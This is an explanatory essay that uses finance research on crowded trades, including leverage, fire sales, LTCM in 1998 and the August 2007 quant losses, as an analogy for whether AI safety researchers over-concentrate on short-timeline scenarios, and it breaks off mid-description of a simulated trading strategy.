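# Crowded trades in finance as an analogy for crowded bets in AI safety research

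## What is a crowded trade, and what would one look like in research?

A crowded trade is a financial position held by so many investors that their own buying and selling changes its return and risk. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, suspect that their field has a similar problem, with too many researchers and funders preparing for the same future, one in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Whether the comparison holds depends on how crowding works in markets.

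### Positions, borrowing and margin calls

An investor who owns a security, such as a share or a bond, has a long position in it and gains if the price rises. A short position is a bet that the price will fall. *Stock Purchases and Sales*, a guide from the US securities regulator (the SEC), describes the usual method, in which the investor borrows the security, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to the lender. The investor keeps the difference if the price has dropped in the meantime and loses money if it has risen.

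Arbitrage combines the two, because the trader buys the cheaper of two nearly identical things and sells the more expensive one. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example of two futures contracts, which are agreements to deliver German government bonds on a later date. One sells for 240,000 marks in London and the other for 245,000 in Frankfurt. If the contracts are exactly alike, a trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain the 5,000-mark difference, because the two prices must meet by the delivery date. But the trader first has to deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges, and if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before the gap closes, the Frankfurt exchange will demand another 5,000 immediately. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the trade was certain to make money by the delivery date.

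Borrowing makes that sort of ending much more likely. A fund with $10 million of its own might borrow $90 million and buy $100 million of bonds. If the bonds rise by 10 percent, the fund doubles its own money, less interest, but if they fall by 10 percent, they are worth only enough to repay the loan, and the fund has lost its $10 million.

Lenders do not usually wait for that. After a fall of only 5 percent, the fund has $5 million of its own money left and holds $95 million of bonds, so its ratio of bonds to its own money has risen from 10 to 19. The lender can make a margin call, a demand for more collateral. If the fund has nothing more to put up and has to return to the old ratio by selling, it must sell $45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it holds.

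Ordinary American investors cannot borrow on that scale to buy shares. Federal Reserve rules cap the initial loan at half the purchase price, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts. The bulletin also warns that a broker can raise its margin requirements at any time and sell a customer's securities without asking. An investor with a margin loan may therefore be right about an asset but unable to choose how long to hold it.

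### Two harms from crowding

The phrase "crowded trade" was in print by March 1999, when the investor David Rocker used it in the financial weekly *Barron's*. Barry Popik's word-history page *Crowded Trade* quotes Rocker's definition, in which a position becomes crowded when "a vast preponderance of investors" hold it. *Crowded Spaces and Anomalies* (Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta, 2023) considers liquidity as well as the number of investors. It defines crowding as many investors holding the same stocks, possibly to the point of exhausting liquidity, meaning the capacity of other traders to buy those stocks from them without a large drop in price.

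A trade is crowded when the investors on one side are more likely to act in step than those on the other. Bouchaud (2021) uses this definition in *Radical Complexity* to explain how one side can be more crowded even though every purchase is somebody else's sale. For example, a hundred funds that bought a share for the same reason may all want to sell it on the same day. The people who sold it to them had their own reasons for selling, so they will not all come back that day to buy.

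Bouchaud separates two fears that investors have about crowding. One is that returns shrink for everyone in the trade. Investors who exploit a wrong price push it towards the right one, which leaves less to gain. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2020) points out that their trading costs also rise, because they all try to buy the same things at the same time. These losses build up gradually, even in calm markets.

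The other fear is that many holders will sell at once. One holder sells, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the asset, and the price falls. Other holders take losses and get margin calls from their lenders, so they sell too, and the price falls further. This is a fire sale, and it can ruin an investor who was right about the asset.

Crowding and borrowing make each other worse, but Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, treats them as separate problems. A crowd of investors with no debt can still compete its own returns away, though no lender can force it to sell. Withdrawals can also force a sale. Most professional arbitrageurs manage other people's money, and Shleifer and Vishny argue that those people may withdraw it after a loss, since they can see the loss but not whether the trade has become more attractive. This matters for research because it is funded largely with other people's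 money and hardly at all with margin loans.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a recent case with both ingredients. The fund Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily to hold shares in chip, memory, data-centre and power companies, and by 2026 much of the market owned them too. When those shares began to fall, many holders sold at the same time, and most AI stocks moved by 30 percent or more in two weeks. On this account, the losses were far too widespread for one fund's mistakes to explain.

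A crowded trade can still be a good one. Bouchaud calls owning the stock market the most crowded trade of all. The market has crashed many times, but over the long run its returns have compensated investors for the crashes. Bouchaud judges a crowded trade by whether that compensation is large enough.

### Short timelines as a bet

AI safety research includes technical work, such as studying how AI systems work internally or limiting what they can do, and policy work on how companies and governments should handle them. Much of this research is sensitive to AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will be able to transform the world. "Short timelines" are scenarios in which that happens within a few years.

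Writers differ on both the threshold and the cut-off. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the full automation of AI research and development as its threshold. Its short, medium and long scenarios reach that threshold by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, respectively. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used roughly human-level general AI as the threshold and counted anything within 20 years as "soon". Those 20 years end in 2035, so the same date can count as "soon" for Cotton-Barratt and fall in Forethought's medium scenario.

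A researcher can bet on short timelines by choosing work that is useful only if AI comes early. Forethought suggests that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if there is little time left, while outreach to school and university students, or building up an AI safety field in China, takes years to produce results. Expecting short timelines can even affect whether people write up their results. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, imagines someone who expects human-level AI within two years saying, "We can't be standing around writing."

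In 2015, Cotton-Barratt set out the argument for giving short timelines extra effort. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on making it safe, so they will have done less work in total than if it comes late. Each further unit of work on a problem tends to achieve less than the one before, so an extra unit should count for more if AI comes early. By this reasoning, the early scenario deserves more effort than its probability and stakes alone would justify.

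This argument relies on neglectedness, the usual term for how little total effort a problem will receive before a solution is needed. Neglectedness depends on what other people do, so every researcher who finds the argument convincing and acts on it makes short timelines a little less neglected and weakens the argument for the next researcher. Traders who follow what Stein calls an "unanchored" strategy, one not based on an independent estimate of what the asset is worth, are in a similar position because they cannot tell how many others are entering the same trade. This similarity is the main reason to think that an idea from finance might apply to research.

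### Matching the terms

The research counterpart of a crowded trade would be a crowded bet, a research direction with so much effort in it that an extra researcher would add more elsewhere. The other finance terms have less exact counterparts in research.

| In a market | In AI safety research |
| --- | --- |
| Investor | Researcher or funder |
| Capital | Working years and grant money |
| Position in an asset | Commitment to a research direction |
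| Return | Reduction in the risk of harm from AI |
| Price | No clear counterpart |
| Lender or outside investor | Perhaps a funder |
| Forced sale | Open question |

Capital has the closest counterpart in research, which is researchers' time. A working year, like a dollar, can go to only one use at a time, so a researcher who spends it on one problem gives up whatever it would have achieved on another.

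The analogy is looser for returns. An investor's return is the investor's own money, while a reduction in risk benefits everyone and doesn't appear on an account statement. Price is even harder to match to something in research. When buyers crowd into a share, its price goes up, and each newcomer can see that it costs more. A researcher who joins a popular research direction may face more competition for jobs, but no published number falls when the next year of work there becomes worth less. There is also no way to take a short position in a research direction, though a person who thinks it overrated can argue against it or work on something else.

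Researchers do not face margin calls, which force traders to sell, but they depend on funders, who can withdraw after a disappointment as outside investors do in Shleifer and Vishny's model. It is not obvious that one withdrawal would set off others.

### Two meanings of "leverage"

"Leverage" has different meanings in the two fields. In finance, it means investing with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses. A fund with $10 million of its own and $100 million of bonds has leverage of ten. In AI safety, leverage usually means something close to effectiveness. Forethought defines it as a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. The terms "financial leverage" and "scenario leverage" distinguish the two meanings.

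A Forethought note estimates that a future without an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if research automation arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by the end of 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then need to cut it by more than about 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the early scenario to have higher leverage. Deciding what to work on also requires the probability of each scenario, which this comparison leaves out. If an early scenario offers three times as much good per unit of effort but is only a fifth as likely, effort aimed at it is worth three fifths as much as effort aimed at the later one.

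The same term can therefore suggest nearly opposite things to the two audiences. An AI safety researcher hears "short timelines are high-leverage" as a reason to work on short-timeline scenarios, while a trader told that a position is highly leveraged thinks first of how small a loss could wipe it out. High scenario leverage involves no debt or lender, and does not by itself make a research field fragile.

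### Shared belief, shared work and excess

A research field is crowded in the harmful sense only when too many of its members do the same work. People who call a field crowded may also mean just that its members believe the same thing or do the same work.

People can act alike while believing different things, or share a belief and act on it differently. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives an example from finance. Two funds use quite different AI models, but both models learn from similar prices and company filings and pursue similar goals, so both funds buy the same assets after good news and sell them after losses. The common trade affects the market regardless of how different the methods behind it are. Likewise, a researcher who expects human-level AI in three years and one who expects it in thirty may both study how to detect deception in AI systems, because the work is useful in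 either case. Two people who both expect it in three years may respond differently, one by testing models at an AI company and the other by drafting legislation.

Many people can work on a problem without crowding it. A thousand people are too few if the problem needs ten thousand. Crowding depends on marginal value, the good that one more unit of money or work would do given what is already there. Suppose early scenarios will receive 900 researcher-years of work in total and late ones 100, and suppose, as Cotton-Barratt does for problems of unknown difficulty, that the value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total. If early and late scenarios are otherwise equally worth preparing for, an extra year does nine times as much good on the late ones, and the early ones are badly crowded. But if early scenarios matter more than nine times as much, counting both their probability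 and their stakes, the extra year should still go to them, even though they already receive most of the work.

A survey of researchers' forecasts can show whether they share a belief, and a count of grants or papers can show whether they work on the same problems. It is much harder to tell whether too many researchers work in one area, because that requires estimating how much one more researcher would add in each area.

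## Why do returns shrink when many investors follow the same strategy?

Traders who exploit a wrong price also correct it, so the profit shrinks as more of them join. This should limit crowding, since nobody would knowingly join a trade with no profit left. In his 2009 presidential address to the American Finance Association, Stein used a simple model to argue that this limit works only when traders can see how much profit remains.

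### When traders know the asset's value

Suppose good news adds F to the value of an asset. For simplicity, set the old price at zero, so the asset is now worth F. Ordinary investors underreact and miss a fraction d of the news, so on their own they would set the price at F(1 − d). If F is 10 and d is 0.4, the price is 6, and anyone who buys at that price will gain 4 when the asset's full value becomes known.

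Arbitrageurs know F, so they buy. Each unit of their capacity buys an amount equal to the gap between value and price, F − P, and their total capacity is n. They buy from the ordinary investors, who think that the asset is worth only F(1 − d) and sell more of it as the price P rises above that. The price settles where purchases equal sales:

n(F − P) = P − F(1 − d), which gives P = F − dF/(1 + n).

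The price is 6 with no arbitrageurs, as before, 8 at n = 1 and 9 at n = 3, so the remaining gain per unit bought falls from 4 to 2 to 1. Profit per unit of capacity falls faster than this gain, because each arbitrageur also buys less when there is less to gain. When n = 1, a unit of capacity buys 2 units and makes 2 on each, for a profit of 4. When n = 3, it buys 1 unit and makes 1. Three times as much capacity therefore earns a smaller total profit, 3 instead of 4.

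Traders don't have to count each other to know when to stay out, because they can compare the price with the value. If it costs 1 to keep a unit of capacity in the trade, newcomers will stop arriving at n = 3, where the price is 9, the value is 10, and the trade no longer pays. However many arbitrageurs enter, they never push the price above 10.

A strategy is anchored when traders have a benchmark to compare the price with. *Learning in Crowded Markets* (Kondor and Zawadowski, 2015) gives the example of a takeover target. The bidder has announced a price, so a trader can compare it with the share price and see how much of the gap earlier buyers have closed.

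### When traders see only the price

Many strategies have no such benchmark. A momentum trader, for example, buys the assets that have recently risen most and bets against those that have fallen most. This can make money if investors underreact to news, because a price that has started to rise will then usually rise further. But the trader has no separate estimate of where the rise should end.

In Stein's second case, arbitrageurs know that ordinary investors underreact but do not know F. They see only the price, and each unit of capacity buys φ units of the asset for every unit by which the price has risen. Setting purchases equal to sales again gives:

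nφP = P − F(1 − d), or P = F(1 − d)/(1 − nφ).

Arbitrageurs have to guess n to choose φ. Suppose they all expect it to be 3. If they knew that n was 3, each unit of capacity would hold 1 unit of the asset at a price of 9. They aim for that outcome by setting φ at one ninth, or about 0.111. If n really is 3, the price is 9 and they do as well as they would have with full knowledge.

The table shows what happens if they are wrong, holding φ fixed for illustration. The asset is worth 10 throughout.

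| Arbitrage capacity (n) | Price if arbitrageurs know the value | Price if they see only the price and expect n = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 9.27 | 12 |
| 6 | 9.43 | 18 |

At n = 4.5, the arbitrageurs have pushed the price past the asset's value, and those who bought at 12 will lose 2 on each unit. At n = 6, the price is 8 too high, twice the error that ordinary investors made on their own. The price overshoots because of feedback, in which extra buying raises the price and the other arbitrageurs mistake the rise for better news and buy more. At n = 9, each unit of price rise would set off another unit of buying, and no price would balance the market.

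The arbitrageurs cannot find their mistake from the price alone. They would see a price of 9 if the asset were worth 10 and n were 3, if it were worth 7.5 and n were 4.5, or if it were worth 5 and n were 6. A crowd here makes the trade look better to the next investor to arrive, whereas in the anchored case it makes the trade look worse.

### Correct on average and still crowded

Traders who know they might be wrong about n will be more cautious, and Stein solves for φ under that uncertainty. In an invented example that illustrates the result, n is 1 or 5 with equal probability, so traders who expect 3 are right on average. They choose the single value of φ that best fits the gains they can expect at each price, which is about 0.089, lower than the 0.111 they would choose if they were sure that n was 3. They end up buying too little if n is 1, when the price is about 6.6, and too much if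 n is 5, when the price is about 10.8.

These traders are all rational and unbiased. Their strategy makes money overall, because they gain 3.4 on each unit in the first case and lose only 0.8 in the second. They therefore have no reason to give it up and will keep overcrowding the trade about half the time.

A crowd that is rare but large does more damage. If n is 1 in 95% of cases and 10 in the other 5%, the same method gives a φ of about 0.075. The price is usually 6.5, but in the rare case it reaches about 24 for an asset worth 10, because the traders have sensibly prepared for the crowd they usually meet. This example assumes that they follow one proportional rule at every price, and real traders might well become suspicious long before 24.

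*Trading in Crowded Markets* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2025) describes a real case, also used by Stein, in which the index company MSCI changed the composition of its stock indices in 2001 and 2002. Funds that track an index have to buy stocks whose weight in it rises and sell those whose weight falls. Because the changes were known in advance, arbitrageurs made the same trades before the index funds could. So many did this that prices overshot and the expected gains did not arrive. The arbitrageurs knew which way the index funds would trade, but not how many other arbitrageurs had already traded ahead of them.

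### Returns before and after publication

If crowding erodes returns, a profitable pattern should fade once many traders know about it. Academic journals make this testable because publication spreads news of a pattern at a known date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. A predictor is a measurable feature of a company, such as its size or the recent rise in its share price, that was associated with higher or lower later returns. For most predictors, they built a portfolio that bought the best-ranked fifth of stocks and shorted the worst-ranked fifth.

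The average portfolio earned 0.582 percent a month during the years the original study covered. It earned 0.402 percent between the end of those years and publication, and 0.264 percent after publication. McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor with its own earlier record and estimate that returns were 26 percent lower in the second period and 58 percent lower after publication.

The second period helps separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading. Researchers who search through enough data will find patterns that are pure luck, and these will fade in new data whether or not any trader has heard of them. But this fading should appear as soon as the original data end, and publication should cause no further drop. So luck can explain at most the first 26 percent drop, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned about the predictor and traded on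 it. That may underestimate the effect of trading, since some traders will have read drafts of the studies before publication.

Falling trading costs and the growth of hedge funds could also have lowered returns over the same decades. When McLean and Pontiff compared predictors within the same month, which removes any general trend, they still found that returns fell 53 percent after publication.

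Other details fit the idea that traders were responsible. After publication, trading volume in the affected stocks rose, and short positions in stocks that the predictor ranked badly rose relative to those in stocks it ranked well. Returns remained higher for predictors that picked out volatile or thinly traded stocks, which are expensive to arbitrage. In *When Anomalies Are Publicized Broadly, Do Institutions Trade Accordingly?*, Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu (2017) found that institutions, especially hedge funds and others that trade often, traded more on 14 well-known patterns once the research and the necessary accounting data were available. They link this increase directly to the fall in returns.

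The erosion was slow and incomplete. For the first two years after publication, returns stayed about where they had been late in the wait for publication, and they reached their lowest point in the third and fourth years. McLean and Pontiff's statistical tests ruled out that the returns had disappeared. Strategies also differed. Earlier work they cite found that the returns to momentum rose after a well-known 1993 paper on it. Stein's unanchored case could produce that rise while traders are still arriving, but a single strategy is weak evidence.

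Researchers disagree more about how much of the total decline to blame on traders. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* examines how far strategies' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return per unit of risk, fall after the original data end. The year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the variation, and the fall is 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. More arbitrage money could cause that, but so could more determined searching for patterns. The other variables that matter, including the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, point to searching. This is a good reason not to attribute the whole 58 percent to crowding, but searching does not explain why returns would fall a second time after publication.

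After publication, a predictor's portfolio also became more correlated with the portfolios of other published predictors and less correlated with those of predictors not yet published. McLean and Pontiff suggest that the same arbitrageurs were trading all the published predictors. An investor who spread money across several published strategies would have been less diversified than it seemed, which matters a good deal if those arbitrageurs have to sell.

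### Crowded stocks with high returns

Chincarini and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They measured how crowded a stock was by dividing the value of institutions' holdings by the value of the shares traded on an average day. If institutions own $500 million of a stock and $10 million of it trades each day, they would need 50 days to sell their shares, even if no one else were selling.

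They used American institutions' holdings from 1980 to 2021, sorted stocks into fifths by crowding each quarter, and followed the returns over the next three months. The most crowded fifth beat the prediction of a standard risk model by 0.54 percent a month, while the least crowded fell short by 0.90 percent. The difference was larger among stocks selected using 11 well-known anomalies, which are return patterns that standard models do not explain. Buying crowded stocks on the favoured side of an anomaly and shorting uncrowded ones on the other side earned an average of 1.78 percent a month after adjusting for risk. For most of the anomalies, this return fell after the anomaly was published, as McLean and Pontiff would expect, but it remained statistically significant for all except one.

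Chincarini and colleagues interpret the extra return as compensation for risk. Investors who know that a crowded stock may be hard to sell in a panic will hold it only if they expect to earn more. In support of this, the researchers found that more crowded stocks were more prone to sharp falls over the following year and more sensitive to changes in market liquidity. The size of institutions' holdings relative to normal trading predicted a stock's returns, but the number of institutions holding it and the share of the company they owned did not. This is what we would expect if the risk comes from the difficulty of selling.

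Risk may not fully explain the gap in returns between the most and least crowded fifths of stocks. Most of the gap comes from the least crowded stocks, which on average earned no more than a risk-free investment. Investors would have to value the safety of those stocks very highly to accept such low returns. Crowded stocks may also have done well because institutions were still buying them. Chincarini and colleagues describe a first stage in which arriving investors produce a burst of returns before the strategy becomes crowded. An earlier study they cite, of actively managed mutual funds, found instead that the most crowded stocks did worse. They suggest the results may differ because that study covered a narrower set of investors.

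The two main findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. McLean and Pontiff followed the same strategies over time and found that returns fell as the strategies became better known. Chincarini and colleagues compared stocks with one another at a given time. A strategy can become less profitable as investors put more money into it, while its most crowded stocks still earn more than its least crowded ones. High recent returns are therefore poor evidence that a trade is uncrowded.

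### More potential entrants, the same crowd

A trade need not become more crowded when more people become able to join it. Kondor and Zawadowski (2019) show this in *Learning in Crowded Markets*, using a model in which traders know how many others could enter but not their own place among them, for example whether they have spotted an opportunity early or late.

The logic is easiest to follow in the extreme case where no trader can find out their place in the queue. In a numerical example from the 2015 version, a trader who enters alone gains 1. Entrants ahead of the trader reduce that gain by 4 times their total amount, because they take the best of the opportunity. Entrants behind raise it by 2 times theirs, because an early trader may later need somebody to sell to. The trader expects half the entrants to be ahead and half behind, so if total entry is X, the expected gain is 1 − 2X + X,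 or 1 − X.

Traders keep entering as long as they expect to gain anything, so X rises to 1 and the gain disappears. Their combined gain, X(1 − X), is largest at X = 0.5. Twice as many traders enter as would be best for the group because each ignores the harm done to the others. If the number of potential entrants doubles, each becomes half as likely to enter, so X stays at 1.

Perfect information also leads to the wrong number of traders. If everyone knows the order of entry, the last trader knows that nobody will follow, so entry stops when 1 − 4X reaches zero, at X = 0.25. This is half the best level because latecomers ignore how their entry would help those already in. Kondor and Zawadowski suggest that this may explain why some well-anchored mispricings last so long. Stein's anchored case does not include this benefit from later arrivals, so it makes a visible benchmark look more reliable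 than it may be.

Between these extremes, traders can pay to learn their position relative to rivals. As the number of rivals grows, this knowledge becomes more valuable, so each trader spends more on learning and enters less often. Once there are enough potential entrants, these adjustments keep total entry exactly constant as more are added. This exact result depends on how Kondor and Zawadowski measure the cost of learning, so real markets will match it only roughly. Spending on learning keeps growing, however, and in the limit it uses up all the traders' gains from the opportunity. Competition therefore does harm through wasted effort, which can't be detected by counting the traders who enter.

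This result is compatible with Stein's. Traders can scale back in proportion only if they know how many rivals they have, and in Stein's unanchored case they do not know this. A sudden, unnoticed increase in the number of traders would still push prices too far.

The 2015 version applies the same equation to academics choosing a research field. Papers that others finish first reduce a researcher's chance of publishing, while later papers bring citations. The drawback of learning is the time it takes to read the existing work and guess what others will find interesting. One important change is that people outside the field benefit from the knowledge, so a number of entrants that is too high for the researchers may be better for everyone else. It is a separate question whether researchers can judge how full a field is without a price to look at.

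### Misjudging the crowd

In Stein's model, traders can crowd a trade even when they are right on average. Kyle and colleagues study traders who are systematically wrong. These traders receive private information about an asset, and some receive much more accurate information than others. The model defines crowding as the share of traders with accurate information, because those traders tend to want the same trades at the same time. Each trader has a belief about that share, which may be wrong.

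Traders who underestimate crowding aim for larger positions and trade more aggressively. They earn less than they expected because the price already reflects more of what they know than they realise. Traders who overestimate crowding hold back and earn more than they expected. Disappointing profits are therefore a clue that a trade is crowded, but Kyle and colleagues point out that traders may take a long time to learn from them.

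It also matters why traders think alike. If they share accurate information, each is wary of dealing with the others, and it becomes harder to trade without moving the price. If they share only random errors, they become more willing to trade with one another, and the market becomes more liquid. A high correlation between traders' signals therefore does not by itself show that a market is crowded in the harmful sense.

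Kyle and colleagues propose using crashes to estimate how wrong traders were. In August 2007, for example, a common strategy in large American stocks lost about 27 percent in a few days and recovered almost completely about three business days later. The model reproduces this fall and recovery if 8.5 percent of traders had accurate information but traders believed that only 5.4 percent did. A seller in a hurry would then have traded about 27 percent too fast. If 15 percent of traders had had accurate information, a sale at the same speed would have pushed the price down by 87 percent. These figures depend on many assumed values, including a market of 60 traders, and on the assumption that one large forced sale started the fall. They show that a small misjudgement could have caused the fall, but not that it did.

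## How did shared positions turn into large losses in 1998 and August 2007?

In their estimate for August 2007, Kyle and colleagues assume that one large forced sale started the crash. One sale can do that much damage only if it sets off a fire sale among other holders, usually because they have borrowed.

### Two funds and one bond

Suppose funds A and B each own $100 million of the same bond. Each put in $20 million of its own money and borrowed $80 million. Their lenders let a fund hold bonds worth at most five times its own money. Buyers are scarce, so every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent.

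Fund A then loses $2 million on something unrelated to the bond. It has $18 million of its own left, which supports only $90 million of bonds, so it gets a margin call and sells $10 million worth. The price falls by 1 percent. This costs A another $0.9 million and B $1 million, which puts both funds over the limit. A must sell another $3.6 million and B $4 million, the price drops by another 0.76 percent, and both get margin calls again.

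One fund's sales can force another to sell even if neither knows the other exists. Each round of selling is smaller than the one before, and the selling dies out after the price has fallen by about 3.4 percent. By then B has lost 16 percent of its own money, although the bond is as likely to pay as before. If B had bought its bonds without borrowing, only A would have had to sell, and the price would have fallen by about 1.5 percent. With a third fund like B in the trade, the first 1 percent fall would force $11.6 million of sales, which would lower the price by another 1.16 percent, so the rounds would at first get larger.

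Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen developed the best-known theory of this loop. In their model, falling prices reduce traders' own money, as in the example, and lenders may also lend less against the same asset when its price swings more. If the lenders to A and B cut their limit on assets from five to four times each fund's own money after the first 1 percent fall, the two funds would have to sell about $44 million in the next round instead of $7.6 million.

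*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) summarises Brunnermeier's account of the financial crisis that began in 2007. The expected losses on mortgages were only about as large as the wealth lost when the US stock market falls by 2 or 3 percent. Brunnermeier therefore looks to how markets amplified those losses to explain the wider damage.

### Long-Term Capital Management

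Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that started trading in 1994. Hedge funds are private, lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people. John Meriwether, who had a reputation as the best bond trader of his generation, led LTCM, and his partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes.

In *Arbitrage*, a book chapter based partly on interviews with the partners, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the kind of trade they made. Investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year US government bond than for one issued a little earlier, because the newest is easier to sell. It loses this advantage as newer bonds replace it. An arbitrageur can therefore short the new bond, buy the old one and wait for the two prices to meet. Changes in interest rates hardly affect the trade, since they move both prices together.

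The gap between the two bonds' yields was rarely much more than a tenth of a percentage point, so trades like this paid well only with borrowed money. In one trade that MacKenzie describes, LTCM used $100 million to $125 million of its own money to hold a $5 billion position and made $35 million within eight months. That was a return of roughly 30 percent on its own money but only 0.7 percent on the whole position.

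LTCM earned about 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20 percent in 1997, according to the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors, leaving $4.8 billion, but apparently kept its positions the same size. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, told MacKenzie that opportunities had been getting scarcer as other arbitrageurs arrived. LTCM therefore entered 1998 with fewer good trades and more debt per dollar of its own capital.

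On 17 August 1998, Russia defaulted on its ruble bonds and devalued the ruble. Investors around the world sold risky or hard-to-sell assets and bought the safest and most easily traded ones, which traders call a flight to quality. LTCM lost little in Russia itself. But in many of its trades, it owned the harder-to-sell asset and was short the easier-to-sell one, expecting the gap between their prices to close. The flight to quality widened these gaps in many markets at once.

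The fund had $4.1 billion of capital at the end of July and lost $1.8 billion of it in August, including $550 million on 21 August. At the end of the month it still held more than $125 billion of assets, which was over 25 times its capital at the start of the year and over 50 times its remaining capital.

LTCM had expected the variety of its trades to protect it. Past correlations between them had typically been 0.1 or less, on a scale where 1 means that two positions always move together, and the fund had assumed a correlation of about 0.3 to be cautious. MacKenzie reports that correlations jumped to around 0.7 in the crisis. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM had diversified across markets but not across strategies, because it was generally betting that gaps would narrow.

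LTCM survived its August 1998 loss. It still had about $4 billion of working capital, including unused credit, and needed only $2.1 billion of this to finance its positions. Its investors could not withdraw quickly, because LTCM had required them to commit their money for at least three years. The danger came from the banks on the other side of its trades.

On 2 September, Meriwether wrote to investors about the loss and invited them to put in more money, because wider gaps meant larger profits for anyone who could wait. The letter was on the internet within minutes. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, outsiders could see the loss much more easily than the opportunity.

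Some of the losses that brought LTCM close to failure came from its banks' fear that it would fail. LTCM and its banks passed collateral back and forth every day as the prices of their contracts changed. Once trading had dried up, a wide range of prices was plausible. A bank that expected LTCM to fail had good reason to choose a price that made LTCM hand over more collateral, because the bank would keep it after a default. Rosenfeld estimated that this cost LTCM about $1 billion on stock-index options alone, nearly half of what the fund lost in September.

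By 21 September, LTCM was at risk of defaulting within two days. It estimated that its 17 largest trading partners stood to lose between $3 billion and $5 billion if it did. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main partners together and urged them to find the least disruptive solution. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion of their own money and took 90 percent of the fund. The previous owners kept about $400 million, roughly a tenth of what their stake had recently been worth. The new owners sold the positions gradually and finished in December 1999.

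### Did imitators make 1998 worse?

MacKenzie accepts that there was a flight to quality but argues that a second process made the losses worse. Other traders had copied LTCM, knowingly or not, until together they held much of its portfolio. MacKenzie calls these overlapping holdings a "superportfolio". When some holders sold, the others lost money and sold too.

The copying began in the 1980s, when Meriwether's group still worked at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Richard Roll, then at Goldman Sachs, told MacKenzie that less skilled traders watched which mortgage bonds the group bought, then tinkered with their own models until they also made the bonds look cheap. LTCM's later success drew in more money. In January 1998, a new fund, Convergence Asset Management, raised $700 million in a month from investors who had been unable to get into LTCM.

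Some of the overlap did not require copying, since anyone who searched for the same sort of price gap would find many of the same trades. Costas Kaplanis, who became Salomon's head of global arbitrage in 1998, called these "consensus trades" when he spoke to MacKenzie.

Some of the selling came before Russia's default. In July 1998, the new owner of Salomon closed Salomon's loss-making American arbitrage desk and had another department sell the positions. That department did not have to answer for the losses, so it sold fast, and Kaplanis says every fund with the same trades lost money as a result. After the default, a large British bank abandoned a trade that would probably have made money if it had waited. Kaplanis attributes this to the managers' dislike of such large swings in value, not to a lender. Elsewhere, trading desks reached their internal risk limits, and hedge funds sold because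 they knew their investors would leave after a big loss.

Imitation and the flight to quality are hard to separate, because either could make most arbitrage trades lose money together. The most useful evidence comes from trades in which neither side was obviously safer. Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, were separately traded companies that shared the income of one oil business in a fixed ratio. In 1997, Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 percent more than that ratio justified. LTCM had bet that this premium would shrink, but it sometimes rose above 17 percent during the crisis.

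A rush of arbitrageurs to close the same bet explains this better than a general wish for safety. The arbitrageurs would all have had to buy back Royal Dutch and sell Shell, while investors seeking safety would have had little reason to prefer either share, since both were claims on the same income. The case isn't perfect, because the premium had already started to rise early in 1998 for unclear reasons.

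Most of the evidence for imitation comes from traders who lost money in 1998 and may prefer to blame other people's selling. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held. MacKenzie makes a good case that imitation added to the losses, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

Another explanation is that LTCM borrowed too much. MacKenzie replies that LTCM's assets were about 27 times its own money in early 1998, which was also the average for the five biggest investment banks at the end of that year. On this view, borrowing explains why the fund was vulnerable but not why prices moved so far. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets treated excessive borrowing as the main policy problem. Both positions can be right, because a fund with no debt could have waited for the gaps to close, however many imitators were selling.

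In *The Sociology of Arbitrage*, Hardie defines "arbitrage" more strictly and argues that much of what goes by that name is similar to most other investing. This does not contradict the evidence of imitation. If Hardie is right, the same kind of crowd could form among investors who don't call themselves arbitrageurs.

### The week of 6 August 2007

In August 2007, large losses hit a different group of hedge funds, the "quants", which pick stocks with statistical models. Market-neutral funds were hit hardest. They buy some stocks and short an equal value of others, so a general rise or fall in the market should make little difference to them. Some of the most consistently profitable quant funds reported that they had lost between 5 and 30 percent so far that month.

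These funds do not publish their trades. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, using the daily prices of about 3,700 American stocks. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. With N stocks, the amount it puts into stock i is

w(i) = −(R(i) − R(m)) / N,

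where R(i) is the stock's return on the previous day and R(m) is the average return of all the stocks. Suppose the average stock rose by 1 percent yesterday. The strategy shorts a stock that rose by 3 percent and buys the same amount of one that fell by 1 percent, since both were two points from the average. It shorts twice as much of a stock that rose by 5 percent.

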